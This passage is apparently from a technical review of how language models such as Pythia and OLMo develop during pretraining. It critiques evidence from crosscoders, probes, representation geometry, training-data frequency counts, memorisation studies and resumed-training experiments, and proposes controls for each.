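Crosscoders solve the numbering problem, but what they learn depends on which checkpoints they are given. The clearest example comes from He and colleagues, who applied a crosscoder to weights instead of activations. They used the readout, the matrix that converts a model's final internal state into a score for each token. The readout has one row per token, so they could follow every row through 32 checkpoints without any text.

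Their Pythia 1B dictionary has 24,576 features and explains 86% of the variation in the rows. To classify a feature's history, they divided its decoder norm at each checkpoint by its maximum. They called a feature early-decaying if it was strong within about the first 60 steps, peaked by about step 200, and was clearly weaker from step 3,000 onward.

By this rule, 24.1% of the features peaked early and decayed. When the researchers fitted a new dictionary to 32 checkpoints starting at step 256, only 0.02% of its features were early-decaying. The first result therefore may not mean that Pythia builds a large set of early features and then discards them.

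The second dictionary's later start, which could have hidden early peaks, is not enough to explain the difference. He and colleagues removed everything before step 256 from the first dictionary's feature histories and classified them again. The share of features that visibly declined was still 25.4%, while the second dictionary had almost no such features over the same period of the same training run.

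The difference must come from fitting the dictionary. Nine of the original 32 checkpoints are from step 128 or earlier, when the readout is still close to its random starting values. The method rescales every checkpoint to the same overall size and gives each equal weight in the reconstruction error. Using features to describe the nearly random rows therefore reduces the error a lot, and those features fade as the rows move away from their starting values. Without the nine checkpoints, such features would reduce the error very little. This mechanism is an inference from the objective, but the experiment shows that the pattern depends on including checkpoints near the start.

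The same problem affects comparisons between model families. OLMo 2 7B had few early-decaying features, but its dictionary started at step 150 because earlier trained checkpoints weren't available, so the result can't show that OLMo's readout develops differently from Pythia's. Results also depend on how early features are defined, because two other rules for identifying them gave 6.5% and 41.0% in the original Pythia dictionary.

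The timing of the readout's main reorganisation varied much less than these percentages. He et al. combined six measures of change and found a peak between steps 512 and about 1,600 in Pythia 160M, 1B and 6.9B. Twenty of their 21 Pythia dictionaries gave this window, and the other gave an adjacent one. Measures that used no dictionary peaked slightly earlier, in the intervals ending at step 256 or 512. In OLMo 2 7B, the peak was between steps 9,000 and 28,000, but it wasn't statistically distinguishable from chance.

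Individual checkpoints can also be unusual. The Pythia 1B dictionary reconstructed step 116,000 noticeably worse than neighbouring checkpoints, and the anomaly also appeared in the raw readout weights. A feature that seems to disappear at that step may not have changed in the rest of the model.

### When the output changes but the feature doesn't

Changes in the readout also make causal measures such as RelIE harder to interpret. A feature in a middle layer affects the model's answer only through the later layers and the readout. If these change, the feature's measured effect can grow even if the feature stays the same. Pythia's readout reorganises between steps 512 and 1,600, within the interval between the 1-billion-token and 4-billion-token checkpoints that Bayazit and colleagues compared.

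By step 512, a probe on the final internal state of Pythia 6.9B could classify subjects as singular or plural almost perfectly, but the model's accuracy in choosing between "is" and "are" was still at chance. Probes given only the words of the prompt, or random numbers in place of the internal states, also stayed near chance, so neither the wording nor the fitting procedure explains the result.

To separate the two kinds of change, He and colleagues kept the internal states fixed and swapped in readouts from other checkpoints. For Pythia 1B at step 256, the readout from step 1,000 lowered the loss on Wikipedia text by 1.50 nats. A later readout still gave a lower loss after they corrected for rotation between the two readout matrices.

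The swap was less conclusive for subject-verb agreement. At step 1,000, the final readout raised Pythia 1B's accuracy from 80.0% to 92.5%, but accuracy was only 56.6% after the same kind of correction. Part of the apparent gain therefore depended on how the two readouts were oriented.

He and colleagues also trained 31M-parameter models that differed only in the readout's learning rate. Each fourfold increase halved the step at which the median feature peaked, from 128 to 64 to 32, and the final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats. This is causal evidence that the readout's learning rate can change when features develop, though it comes from one run per setting. The readout holds 42% of the parameters in these models, compared with about 10% in Pythia 1B, so the effect may be smaller in larger models.

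### Probes and fragility

A probe needs no dictionary because the researcher decides in advance which property to look for. But its accuracy can reach a ceiling early in training. In Reblitz-Richardson's study of OLMo 2 1B, the probe for morally loaded words was 94% accurate at step 4,000 and 95% at step 36,000.

To detect changes after that point, Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the activations and recorded the smallest amount that brought the probe's accuracy below 60%:

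$$\sigma_\ell^* = \min\{\sigma : A(f_\ell,\, h_\ell + \varepsilon) < 0.6\}, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Here $A$ is the accuracy of probe $f_\ell$ on the activations $h_\ell$ of layer $\ell$. A low critical noise $\sigma_\ell^*$ means the representation is fragile. Averaged across layers, the critical noise fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, so the representation seemed to become more fragile while accuracy stayed the same.

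Most of this change came from the size of the activations, because the same noise damages small activations more than large ones. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled each layer's activations to a standard size at every checkpoint, critical noise barely changed, going from 13.8 to 15.0. The headline finding that fragility keeps changing after accuracy saturates therefore largely disappears with rescaling.

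The paper describes this as a problem only when comparing layers, and still recommends unscaled noise for comparing checkpoints at a fixed layer. Its own results are evidence against that advice, because rescaling also removed most of the change over training.

Fragility may still detect some differences that accuracy misses. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned the step 1,000 checkpoint on three texts, and probe accuracy ended at 74% or 75% in every case. With rescaling, critical noise was 1.37 for repeated moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for ordinary prose. The evidence is thin, since the 95% interval for the difference between the moral statements and moral stories ran from 0.01 to 0.91.

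The study also shows why a simple-to-complex order needs a baseline. Reblitz-Richardson trained a classifier on the words alone, without the language model, and compared its accuracy with the probes' onsets.

| Property | Accuracy from words alone | Onset of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded words | 86% | Step 1,000 |
| Sentiment | 80% | Step 2,000 |
| Moral meaning from combined words | 63% | Step 5,000 |
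| Word order and grammar | 59% | Step 6,000 |

Probes succeeded earlier for properties that were easier to guess from individual words. The order in which the probes succeeded may therefore reflect the test sentences as much as the order in which the model learns concepts.

Testing a probe on a new kind of sentence gives better evidence. Reblitz-Richardson trained the probe for combined meaning on three types of sentence and tested it on a fourth that shared almost none of their key words. Accuracy rose from 55% in the untrained model to 67% at step 2,000 and about 82% by step 9,000. A classifier using words alone reached only about 60%, so the probe was detecting more than familiar vocabulary.

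### The overall geometry of representations

Another approach ignores individual features and measures how many directions a model's activations occupy. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, took the final layer's activation at the last token of many texts and calculated

$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big),$$

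where $p_i$ is the share of the variance along direction $i$. If the variance is spread evenly over 100 directions, RankMe is 100.

In Pythia models from 160M to 12B and in OLMo 2 1B and 7B, Li and colleagues found three phases in RankMe. It fell sharply while the learning rate was rising, then grew by a factor of two to three, then fell again as variance became concentrated in fewer directions. The pattern also appeared in the middle layers. OLMo 2 7B showed signs of further expansion and contraction later in training, so long runs may have more than three phases.

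During the expansion, Pythia's predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short word sequences in its corpus. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, came during the later contraction. Li and colleagues describe these links as primarily correlational.

They also reproduced the three phases in a simple mathematical model. Contraction occurred only when some tokens were much more common than others and the model had fewer internal dimensions than tokens in its vocabulary. Replacing the usual training loss with squared error also eliminated it. These results suggest a possible cause, but the simple model has no attention heads, and the researchers didn't repeat the tests in full language models.

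RankMe can't identify which feature appeared or disappeared, because very different sets of features can occupy the same number of directions. The directions with the most variance also aren't necessarily the most useful. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten directions with the most variance in Pythia 1B, its accuracy on a science test fell from 83.8% to 22.5%. When they removed only those ten, accuracy was 84.9%. This also matters for crosscoders, because minimising squared error prioritises high-variance directions.

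### Controls for a claim about feature development

Many groups have enough compute to repeat a crosscoder analysis. Bayazit and colleagues estimate that it takes about six hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, for two checkpoints of a 1B model, and twelve hours for three. But repeating the analysis with a new dictionary seed only tests the dictionary. Testing whether the model's development repeats requires another training run of the model, which PolyPythias provides for sizes up to 410M.

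| Control | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Refit the dictionary with different checkpoints, including a version without those near step 0 | A feature history created by the choice of checkpoints |
| Change the dictionary's seed, width and sparsity penalty | A feature found only with one setting |
| Report reconstruction error separately for each checkpoint | Features that look absent because the dictionary fits that checkpoint poorly |
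| Rescale activations at each checkpoint | A change in size mistaken for a change in representation |
| Remove features directly, report signed effects, and compare with similar random features | Inaccurate gradient estimates, hidden reversals and general damage to the model |
| Test probes on the untrained model, shuffled labels, words alone and new sentence types | A property that the probe could detect without the model having learned it |
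| Compare probes with the model's answers, and swap readouts | A change in the readout mistaken for a new feature |
| Label features without knowing their dates, then test the labels on new text | Interpretations influenced by the expected order |
| Repeat the analysis on models trained with other seeds | A sequence specific to one training run |

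## Testing whether training-data counts predict what a model learns

Models tend to learn about common things before rare ones. Because Pythia and OLMo come with their training text, researchers can test how closely a feature or ability follows how often its subject has appeared in training. In these models, counts have helped predict which multiplications a model gets right, which facts it represents in a simple form, and which of two countries it calls larger. Most of this evidence is correlational, and common items are often easier as well.

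### Running the test

1. Define the item and what counts as an occurrence. For a country, this means adding up its alternative names ("U.S.A.", "United States") and watching for other meanings, since Georgia is also a US state. For a fact such as "the capital of France is Paris", it usually means counting passages that contain both names.
2. Count occurrences in the batches before each checkpoint, using the lookup that recovers the text behind a step.
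3. Measure the feature or ability at the same checkpoints. A graded score, such as the log-probability of the right answer, is safer than accuracy alone.
4. Record whatever else might make an item easy, such as its length in tokens or the difficulty of the question.
5. Fit the relationship on some items and predict the rest. If the items are pairs of countries, hold out whole countries, because two pairs that both include France are not independent.

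A simple version of the model to fit is

$$y_i(t) = a_t + b_t \log\big(1 + c_i(t)\big) + \gamma_t^{\top} z_i + \varepsilon_i(t),$$

where $y_i(t)$ is the score for item $i$ at step $t$, $c_i(t)$ is its count so far, $z_i$ lists the other properties, and $\varepsilon_i(t)$ is the error. The main question is whether adding the count improves predictions for held-out items, compared with using only the other properties.

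### When an exact running count helps

Counting up to each checkpoint is laborious, and for common items it adds little. Suppose that an item occurs $n$ times in a run of $T$ steps and that the corpus is well shuffled. Each occurrence then has a probability of $t/T$ of falling in the first $t$ steps, so the count so far has

$$\text{mean} = n\,\frac{t}{T}, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{n\,\frac{t}{T}\Big(1-\frac{t}{T}\Big)}.$$

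A Pythia run has 143,000 steps. An item that occurs 1,430 times in the run should therefore occur about 10 times by step 1,000, give or take about 3.

| Occurrences in the whole run | Expected by step 1,000 | Standard deviation | Deviation as a share of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 143 | 1 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 1,430 | 10 | 3.2 | 32% |
| 14,300 | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 1,430,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

For common items, the logarithm of the count so far is close to $\log n + \log(t/T)$. The second term is the same for every item at a given checkpoint, so it is absorbed into $a_t$ in the regression. Using final counts instead would therefore give almost the same fit.

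Some designs use a measure whose expected value is the same at every training step. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models asked for the larger of two countries name the one that has appeared more often in their training data. Its measure is the logarithm of the ratio between the two countries' counts up to a given checkpoint. China occurs 441 million times in the OLMo 2 corpus and Luxembourg 6.8 million times, so the expected ratio is about 65 to 1 at every checkpoint. Because this ratio stays constant, a change in how well it predicts a model's answers must come from a change in the model.

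Mentions also come in clumps, so running counts are less predictable than the formula suggests. If the 1,430 mentions are in 143 passages of ten mentions each, the expected count by step 1,000 is still 10, but the standard deviation rises to about 10. The chance that the model has read no mentions by that step is then 37%, compared with less than one in 20,000 if the mentions are separate.

The formula also assumes the mixture of text stays the same throughout the run. This assumption fails in OLMo's mid-training, where mathematics and instructions suddenly become more common. Exact data order is therefore most useful for rare items, items that appear in clumps, and runs that change their data partway through.

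### Arithmetic and trivia in Pythia

Biderman and colleagues used training-data counts up to each checkpoint to study when frequency starts to affect performance. For arithmetic, they asked the deduplicated Pythia models to add or multiply two numbers, the first from 0 to 99 and the second from 1 to 50. For each first number, they averaged accuracy over all the second numbers and compared it with how often the first number had appeared in the training data so far. For factual knowledge, they used TriviaQA with four solved examples in each prompt, and counted the training sequences that contained all the main entities in a question and its answer.

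The Pythia paper reports a phase change after step 65,000 (136 billion tokens), when accuracy began to correlate with the frequency of task-relevant terms in the training data for models with 2.8 billion parameters or more. It reports no such correlation at earlier checkpoints and little in smaller models.

Their own multiplication results don't fit this description well. The table shows the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the most and least frequent tenths of first numbers when the prompt includes four solved examples.

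| Step | 160M | 1B | 2.8B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 91,000 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

The gap in the two larger models was already about 30 points at step 39,000, and it kept growing with no obvious change at step 65,000. For multiplication, "growing from early in training" is therefore a better description than "phase change", though the trivia results may fit the stated step more closely.

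The claim about small models also depends on the prompt. With no solved examples, the final gap was smallest in the 2.8B model, at 4.0 points, compared with 12.2 in the 160M model, 15.2 in the 1B and 42.2 in the 12B.

#### Do small models lack the effect?

Models below a billion parameters did badly at arithmetic even with 16 solved examples. Low accuracy limits the possible gap between frequent and rare numbers, because a model that is right 4% of the time on its best numbers can't have a gap of more than 4 points. Suppose a small model scores 4% on frequent numbers and 1% on rare ones, while a large model scores 80% and 50%. The gaps are 3 points and 30 points, but in both models the odds of a correct answer are about four times as high for frequent numbers as for rare ones.

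The published gaps therefore can't show that small models are insensitive to frequency. A fairer test would use the log-probability of the correct answer, or a task that small models can do. For example, Pythia 160M can choose between "is" and "are", so a researcher could count how often each noun appears in the training data and test whether the model learns agreement earlier for common nouns.

Another problem with multiplication is that frequent numbers tend to be easier to multiply. Small and round numbers are common in text, and multiplying by 0, 1 or 10 is easy however often a model has read those numbers. The gap between frequent and rare numbers may therefore widen because the model learns easy multiplications first. Comparing numbers of similar difficulty but different frequency would help to separate the effects of frequency and difficulty.

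Kuditipudi and colleagues found that the model labelled 2.8B deduplicated was probably trained on the standard Pile. If so, counts from the deduplicated text come from the wrong corpus, which also weakens the 2.8B results. The error probably makes little difference to the ranking of numbers below 100, but it could matter more for trivia, where the relevant entities are rarer and deduplication may remove many of their mentions.

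### Passages a model has read once

Memorisation is the extreme case for training-data counts because it concerns whether training on a passage only once or a few times has a measurable effect on a model. Biderman and colleagues tested whether Pythia models recall text better when it appears later in training. They gave the models the first 32 tokens of training sequences and checked whether the models reproduced the next 32 exactly.

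"Pythia: A Suite for Analyzing Large Language Models Across Training and Scaling" counted the memorised sequences in each group of 512 and found that the counts for the 12B models closely followed a Poisson distribution, as they would if memorised sequences were scattered at random. The paper concluded that a sequence's position in training has little effect on whether it is memorised.

That test isn't sensitive to small trends, because it compares the overall distribution of counts and ignores their order. If the average group contained five memorised sequences and the rate rose steadily over training from 10% below average to 10% above, the variance of the counts would increase by only about 2%, which would be hard to see in the paper's plots.

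Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, used a more sensitive measure and did find an effect of position. For text read at step $g$, they compared its change in log-likelihood with the change for validation text that the model never read:

$$\hat\tau_{g,c} = \big[\bar Y_c(g) - \bar Y_{g-1}(g)\big] - \big[\bar Y_c(\infty) - \bar Y_{g-1}(\infty)\big].$$

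Here $\bar Y_c(g)$ is the average log-likelihood, at checkpoint $c$, of the text the model trained on at step $g$, and $\infty$ marks the validation text. If the log-likelihood of the training text rises by 5 and that of the validation text by 3, training on the text accounts for 2 of the 5. This assumes that both sets would have improved equally if the model had trained on neither.

Lesci and colleagues applied this to the deduplicated models, sampling 100 sequences from every 1,000 steps and using 2,000 validation sequences. The immediate effect of reading a sequence was larger early in training and followed the learning rate, but much of it then faded. By the end of the first pass through the corpus, the effect was no longer statistically significant for many groups of sequences, and it was strongest for those read last. They suggest that large updates early in training overwrite what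 the model has just stored, and that the smaller updates near the end overwrite less.

The order test that Kuditipudi and colleagues applied to Pythia and OLMo relies on the same bias toward recent text. They could still detect the order of the first pass in an OLMo 7B model after another 2.3 trillion tokens of training, but they needed 256 million tokens of test text to do so.

These results are compatible with the original one because even a correlation of 0.1, at the top of the order test's typical range, explains only 1% of the variation between passages. Position affects how well a model remembers text, but it poorly predicts whether the model will recite a particular passage.

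#### Was the passage memorised, or just easy?

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, followed 128 passages through the training of Pythia models from 160M to 6.9B parameters. Half were passages the finished model could recite by the 32-token test, and the researchers divided these by whether they had more than five copies in the training text. The other half had similar numbers of copies, but the finished model could not recite them.

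In Pythia 1B, the loss on memorised passages diverged from the loss on other passages by step 256 for the heavily copied group and by step 1,000 for the rare group. By step 10,000, the model's top prediction was correct for more than 80% of the tokens in memorised passages, almost twice the share in other passages. Eichin and colleagues conclude that much memorisation happens very early, perhaps before the model has learned basic grammar.

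The expected counts make this conclusion doubtful for rare passages. In a shuffled run, a passage with five copies has about a 3% chance of appearing by step 1,000 and about a 30% chance by step 10,000. The model had probably not trained on most of these passages when their loss separated from the rest. They may have been easier to predict from the start, or the corpus may have contained near-copies that the exact-match count missed.

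Early memorisation is more plausible for passages with very many copies, but a passage needs about 560 copies for an average of one to appear in training by step 256.

Pythia's exact data order would be valuable here because researchers could look up the batch that contained each rare passage and compare the loss just before and just after it. Eichin and colleagues instead added the passages to a simulated training update at each checkpoint. This shows how the model would respond to training on a passage at that point, but not whether it had already been trained on that passage.

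The passages also differed early in training in how easily the model could predict them. A simple classifier using only the loss at step 10,000 identified with 84.4% accuracy which held-out passages Pythia 1B would memorise. Adding measures based on gradients raised this to 90.6%. Since the model had probably not yet read most of the rare passages, some of this accuracy must come from the text itself rather than the model's memory of it.

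Exact recitation is also a fragile measure. Eichin and colleagues could not get exact recitation for 10% to 20% of the sequences they sampled from EleutherAI's published list of memorised text. They attribute this to small numerical differences between computers, which can change one token and make the whole passage fail the exact-match test. These differences have less effect on the share of correct tokens or the log-likelihood.

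### Facts and linear features

Counts can also predict how a model represents facts. For some relations, such as the one between a country and its capital, a single linear map approximately converts the model's internal state for the subject, $s$, into its state for the object, $o$:

$$o \approx W s + b.$$

The same $W$ and $b$ have to work for every country. One test of such a map is its causality. Researchers use the map to calculate a change to the state for "France" that should make the model answer "Rome" instead of "Paris", then check whether the model gives that answer. A causality of 0.9 means that 90% of these edits succeed.

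The most direct test of whether these maps follow the training text comes from the study that introduced BatchSearch, a tool for counting terms batch by batch, which Chan and colleagues later adapted. It covered OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and GPT-J, an older 6-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile. The researchers counted how often the subjects and objects of each relation occurred together, and found a strong correlation between this count and the quality of the map. Average causality passed 0.9 at these counts:

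| Model | Co-occurrences of subject and object |
|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 1,097 |
| OLMo 7B | 1,998 |
| OLMo 1B | 4,447 |

The smaller OLMo model needed about 2.2 times as many co-occurrences as the larger one. This comparison is fairly well controlled because both models were trained on Dolma 1.7. The difference between GPT-J and OLMo is harder to interpret because they were trained on different corpora, and a co-occurrence in one corpus may be more informative than in the other.

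Linear maps formed consistently above the co-occurrence thresholds, but also for some less frequent relations. Map quality also correlated with how accurately the model answered questions about the relation when given examples in the prompt. Frequent relations may therefore have better maps partly because the model knows them better, so the correlation between co-occurrence and map quality alone can't show that co-occurrence causes the linear form.

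The most useful finding for a study of development is that the relationship held throughout pretraining, including at an OLMo checkpoint after only 41 billion tokens. At a single checkpoint, a threshold in the count so far looks just like a threshold in the final count. Comparing checkpoints separates the two. If the count so far is what matters, a relation with $n$ co-occurrences in the whole run should develop a good map at about

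$$t^* = T\,\frac{c^*}{n},$$

where $c^*$ is the threshold. With a threshold of 2,000, a relation with 20,000 co-occurrences should reach it a tenth of the way through training, and one with 200,000 should reach it after 1%. Researchers could make these predictions for held-out relations before looking at the checkpoints. Final counts would be good enough for this, because random variation in a count of 2,000 is only about 2% if the mentions are separate.

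The study also tested the reverse prediction, using the quality of a model's linear maps to estimate how often a term appeared in its training data. The researchers trained a regression to do this on one model, then applied it to a model trained on a different corpus. The error was low, which suggests that the relationship isn't specific to one model family. The regression could also help outsiders estimate what is in a model's unpublished training text. To be convincing for that use, its estimates should be better than those from the model's answer probabilities alone, which also tend to be higher for facts that are common in the training text.

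### Which country is larger?

A model can answer a question correctly without knowing the fact, by picking the answer that appears more often in its training data. Chan and colleagues studied this with questions such as whether France or Brazil has the larger area. They used nine comparisons covering countries, US states, universities, films and people, and asked each in both directions (for instance, which is larger and which is smaller).

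At each checkpoint, they fitted a logistic regression to the model's choices with three predictors:

- the logarithm of the ratio between the two counts so far;
- a preference for the first or last name in the question;
- the logarithm of the ratio between the true values, such as the two areas.

Each pair appeared in both orders, so a preference for a position could not be mistaken for a preference for a particular country. To measure how much each predictor mattered, the researchers removed it and recorded how far the regression's accuracy fell. This method can understate the importance of predictors that overlap. Country counts and areas have a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales, so when one is removed, the other can partly replace it.

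#### Small models trained for the purpose

The researchers first trained models with 163 million parameters on about a billion tokens of OLMo 2's corpus, passing over it twice. They mixed in different amounts of artificial text that stated correct comparisons, and used three seeds for each mixture.

| Artificial text | Follows frequency | Follows position | Follows true areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% or 0.01% | Peaks at step 200, fades by step 1,000 | Until the end | Never |
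| 0.1% | Same | For a shorter period | From about step 2,500 |
| 1% | Same | No clear phase | Within the first 1,000 steps |

The effect of frequency came first in every mixture. Its measured peak was at step 200, the first checkpoint after the start of training, so the true peak may have come earlier.

The model could have answered correctly by memorising the artificial comparisons, so the researchers trained another model with 20% of country pairs left out of the artificial text. Its answers came to agree with the true areas about as closely on those pairs as on the others, which rules out memorising each pair separately. But every country still appeared in other comparisons, so the model could have learned a ranking of countries from them without learning any areas. Leaving out all comparisons involving certain countries would be a stronger test.

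#### OLMo 2 from 1B to 32B

Chan and colleagues then applied the same regression to 26 checkpoints of each OLMo 2 model, with no artificial text. When asked which country is larger, models of all four sizes gave answers that briefly tracked frequency and then position. Only the two largest models' answers went on to track the true areas.

| Model | Begins to follow true areas | Accuracy at step 2,000 | Accuracy at the end of main pretraining |
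|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | Never | 66.7% | 60.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Never | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| OLMo 2 13B | About 1 trillion tokens | 68.2% | 74.4% |
| OLMo 2 32B | About 400 billion tokens | 61.5% | 84.5% |

The 1B and 7B models were more accurate about the areas of countries at step 2,000 than at the end of training. At step 2,000 they were choosing the more familiar name, which is right more often than not because large countries tend to appear more often in text. Someone who looked only at accuracy could wrongly conclude that the models had learned the areas and later forgotten them.

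Asking for the smaller item is a good control because picking the more frequent item then usually gives the wrong answer. At the 32B model's first trained checkpoint, after about 9 billion tokens, frequency was the strongest predictor in 15 of the 18 versions of the task. Those 15 included eight of the nine versions that asked for the smaller or earlier item, so partial knowledge can't explain the pattern.

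The three predictors don't explain why the 1B model's accuracy fell to 44.3% after about 700 billion tokens. Each pair appears in both orders, so always choosing the same position gives exactly 50%. The model must therefore have chosen the wrong country more often than the right one among pairs where order didn't change its answer. Neither following frequency nor following position would be expected to produce this.

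OLMo 2's first trained checkpoints come too late to show when the effect of frequency begins, so the researchers repeated the first 1,000 steps of the 1B model's training and tested the model every 200 steps. Frequency was already the strongest predictor at step 200 in seven of the nine tasks, but its importance varied widely. Removing it lowered the regression's accuracy by 21.3 percentage points for the areas of US states but by only 0.6 for the release years of films.

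#### Making countries equally common

To test whether unequal frequencies cause the early frequency phase, Chan and colleagues trained more of the small models on text that mentioned all countries about equally often. In the ordinary mixture, the most common country appeared about 6,800 times as often as the rarest. When they evened out both the natural and the artificial text, the ratio fell to 11. The frequency phase then nearly disappeared, and the models learned to follow the true values sooner.

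In a similar experiment on people's birth years, the early phase instead depended mainly on whether the artificial text mentioned people equally often. The researchers suggest this is because people are much rarer than countries in the natural text, so the artificial sentences make up more of the training text about them.

These experiments give causal evidence that the choice of text affects the early phase, but they don't isolate the effect of frequency. To make countries equally common, the researchers had to select different passages, with less about US politics and more about places that are rarely in the news. This changed the subject matter as well as the counts, and the change in subject matter may explain some of the effect.

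## Changing the data or the training run to test a cause

The researchers who made countries equally common in the training text could test a cause because they trained new models. Released checkpoints come from a single completed run, so they can show that an induction head formed near step 500 when the training text was full of repetition, but not whether it would have formed later with less repetition. Nearly everything in a model changes during the first thousand steps, so most early changes will correlate with one another whether or not one causes another. Testing a cause requires a second run that differs from the first in one known respect. Restarting from a released checkpoint is usually the way to do this with the least compute.

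### Resuming a run and checking the restart

Besides the weights, a faithful restart needs:

- **The optimiser's state.** Adam, the method that turns errors into updates, keeps running averages of recent gradients and their squares. A gradient is the list of directions in which small changes to the weights would alter the loss.
- **The position in the learning-rate schedule.**
- **The random state**, meaning the position of each random-number generator the program uses.
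- **The data position**, so that the model reads the batch that came next in the original run.
- **The loss scale**, for models trained in 16-bit arithmetic. This factor keeps small gradients from rounding to zero.

A one-step replay tests whether a restart reproduces the original run. It loads the state saved at step $t$, trains on the next batch, and compares the loss and the new weights with the original run's. The loss alone is a weak check because the program calculates it before updating the weights. A matching loss confirms the loaded weights and the batch, but an error in the optimiser's state shows up only in the updated weights or in later losses.

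The spacing of Pythia's checkpoints makes it hard to check that a restarted run reproduces the original. The only checkpoints one step apart are at steps 0, 1 and 2, when the learning rate is so low that the weights barely change. From step 1,000, checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so a researcher has to compare several logged losses or replay all 1,000 steps. An exact match is also unlikely on different hardware. A researcher can instead restart twice, once with the change and once without, and compare the two runs.

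Pythia's usual download contains only the weights. EleutherAI's *Pythia-1B GPT-NeoX Checkpoints* contains the original training files, including the optimiser state and training settings at each step. Pythia Paths found the schedule position and random state in the files it sampled, though naming and coverage vary between repositories. Ai2 has released optimiser states and the data order for OLMo. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) used them to resume training the 1B and 7B models.

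In one set of runs, Chang and colleagues reset the optimiser instead of restoring its state. Training was unstable for the first few steps, and they think this is why the models learned unusually little from facts shown only once, at the start. A run that begins at step 0 avoids the problem because Adam has no averages to restore yet.

### Changing pronouns at the end of Pythia's training

Biderman and colleagues tested whether the frequency of gendered pronouns in the training text affects a model's gender bias. They restarted the deduplicated 70M, 410M, 1.4B and 6.9B models 21 billion tokens before the end of training and repeated that last 7% with the same text in the same order, but with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. They also did this for the last 63 billion tokens (21%) of the 1.4B model's training.

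| Test | What it measures | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| WinoBias | How often the model picks the stereotyped pronoun for an occupation, where 50% means no bias | Fell in every altered run, and went from above 50% to below it in the 6.9B model |
| CrowS-Pairs | How often the model finds the more stereotyped of two sentences more probable | Fell at every size, most clearly in the larger models, which were more biased to begin with |
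| LAMBADA | Whether the model can predict the last word of a passage | No major loss of accuracy |

The original run is a good control because both runs share the same training up to the restart and then use the same documents in the same order, apart from the replaced pronouns. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the replacement changed the scores. Comparing two models trained on different corpora would give weaker evidence, because the corpora would differ in much more than their pronouns.

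The pronoun replacement is weaker evidence about bias itself. If WinoBias has equal numbers of masculine and feminine answers, a model that always chose "her" would score 50% and look unbiased. A general preference for "her" can't explain the 6.9B model's score below 50%, but it could explain much of the drop at other sizes. Reporting scores separately for "him" and "her" would show how much of the drop it explains. The replacement also left names and nouns unchanged, producing text like "John lost her keys", so it weakened the link between names and pronouns as well as changing pronoun frequency.

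Each condition had one altered run, which was compared with the original run instead of an unaltered restart. Replacing an unrelated pair of common words would show how much any such replacement changes the scores. Biderman and colleagues also leave open whether the fluctuations in CrowS-Pairs scores during training reflect changes in the models or an unreliable test.

The altered stretches begin near steps 133,000 and 113,000, both in the deduplicated models' second pass through the corpus, so the models had already trained on these passages with the original pronouns. The experiment therefore shows that late training can shift a bias, but it doesn't show how the bias first formed. EleutherAI has released the altered 70M model, so anyone can compare its heads with the original's without training a model.

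### Inserting invented facts into OLMo's training

Chang and colleagues trained OLMo on facts that could not have been in its earlier training data. They had GPT-4 write 120 passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, and added them to the training batches when they resumed training from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They put each passage at the start of a training window and cut the same number of tokens from the end, so the batch size stayed the same.

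Forty passages appeared ten times each, at intervals of 100 steps. Another 40 appeared ten times each in different wordings, and the last 40 appeared once. The team tracked the log-probability, $\ell$, that the model assigned to the missing words in 1,800 test sentences. Some sentences came straight from the passages, some were paraphrases, and some required combining several statements.

The log-probability rose right after each exposure and then partly fell back. The gain was largest for sentences repeated word for word and smallest for those that required combining statements. With repeated exposure, the gains accumulated faster than they faded. This accumulation gives a causal basis for the link between how often a fact occurs and how well a model knows it. The immediate gain was larger in the 7B model than in the 1B model, but it was no larger at later checkpoints than at earlier ones.

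To measure forgetting, the team calculated the share of the gain that remained $t$ steps after its peak:

$$R(t) = \frac{\ell(t_{\text{peak}} + t) - \ell_{\text{before}}}{\ell(t_{\text{peak}}) - \ell_{\text{before}}}.$$

In the 7B model resumed at 500 billion tokens, $R$ for exact sentences fell by about 0.25 with every tenfold increase in $t$ when passages were repeated word for word, and by 0.21 when they were reworded. Word-for-word repetition produced a larger gain at first, but that gain faded faster, and the two methods ended at similar levels.

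Chang and colleagues extend these lines to estimate when the gain would vanish, which for the word-for-word passages is after about 105 billion tokens. They suggest that a model may never learn a fact if the gaps between its appearances are longer than this kind of limit, however long training lasts. But they followed the model for less than 7 billion tokens after the last insertion, so the estimate depends on the trend continuing for more than 15 times as long as they observed it.

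The claim that larger batches slow forgetting also needs a better control. Reducing the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128 lowered the estimated vanishing point to about 3 billion tokens, but those runs also reset the optimiser, so either change could have contributed to the drop. A run that resets the optimiser but keeps the batch at 2,048 would separate the two effects.

### Tracing induction heads to training examples

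The earliest OLMo checkpoint from which that study resumed training was at 168 billion tokens, long after induction heads form. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* directly tested what causes them to form. It identified training samples that seemed to promote an induction head, then retrained Pythia models without those samples or with extra copies of them.

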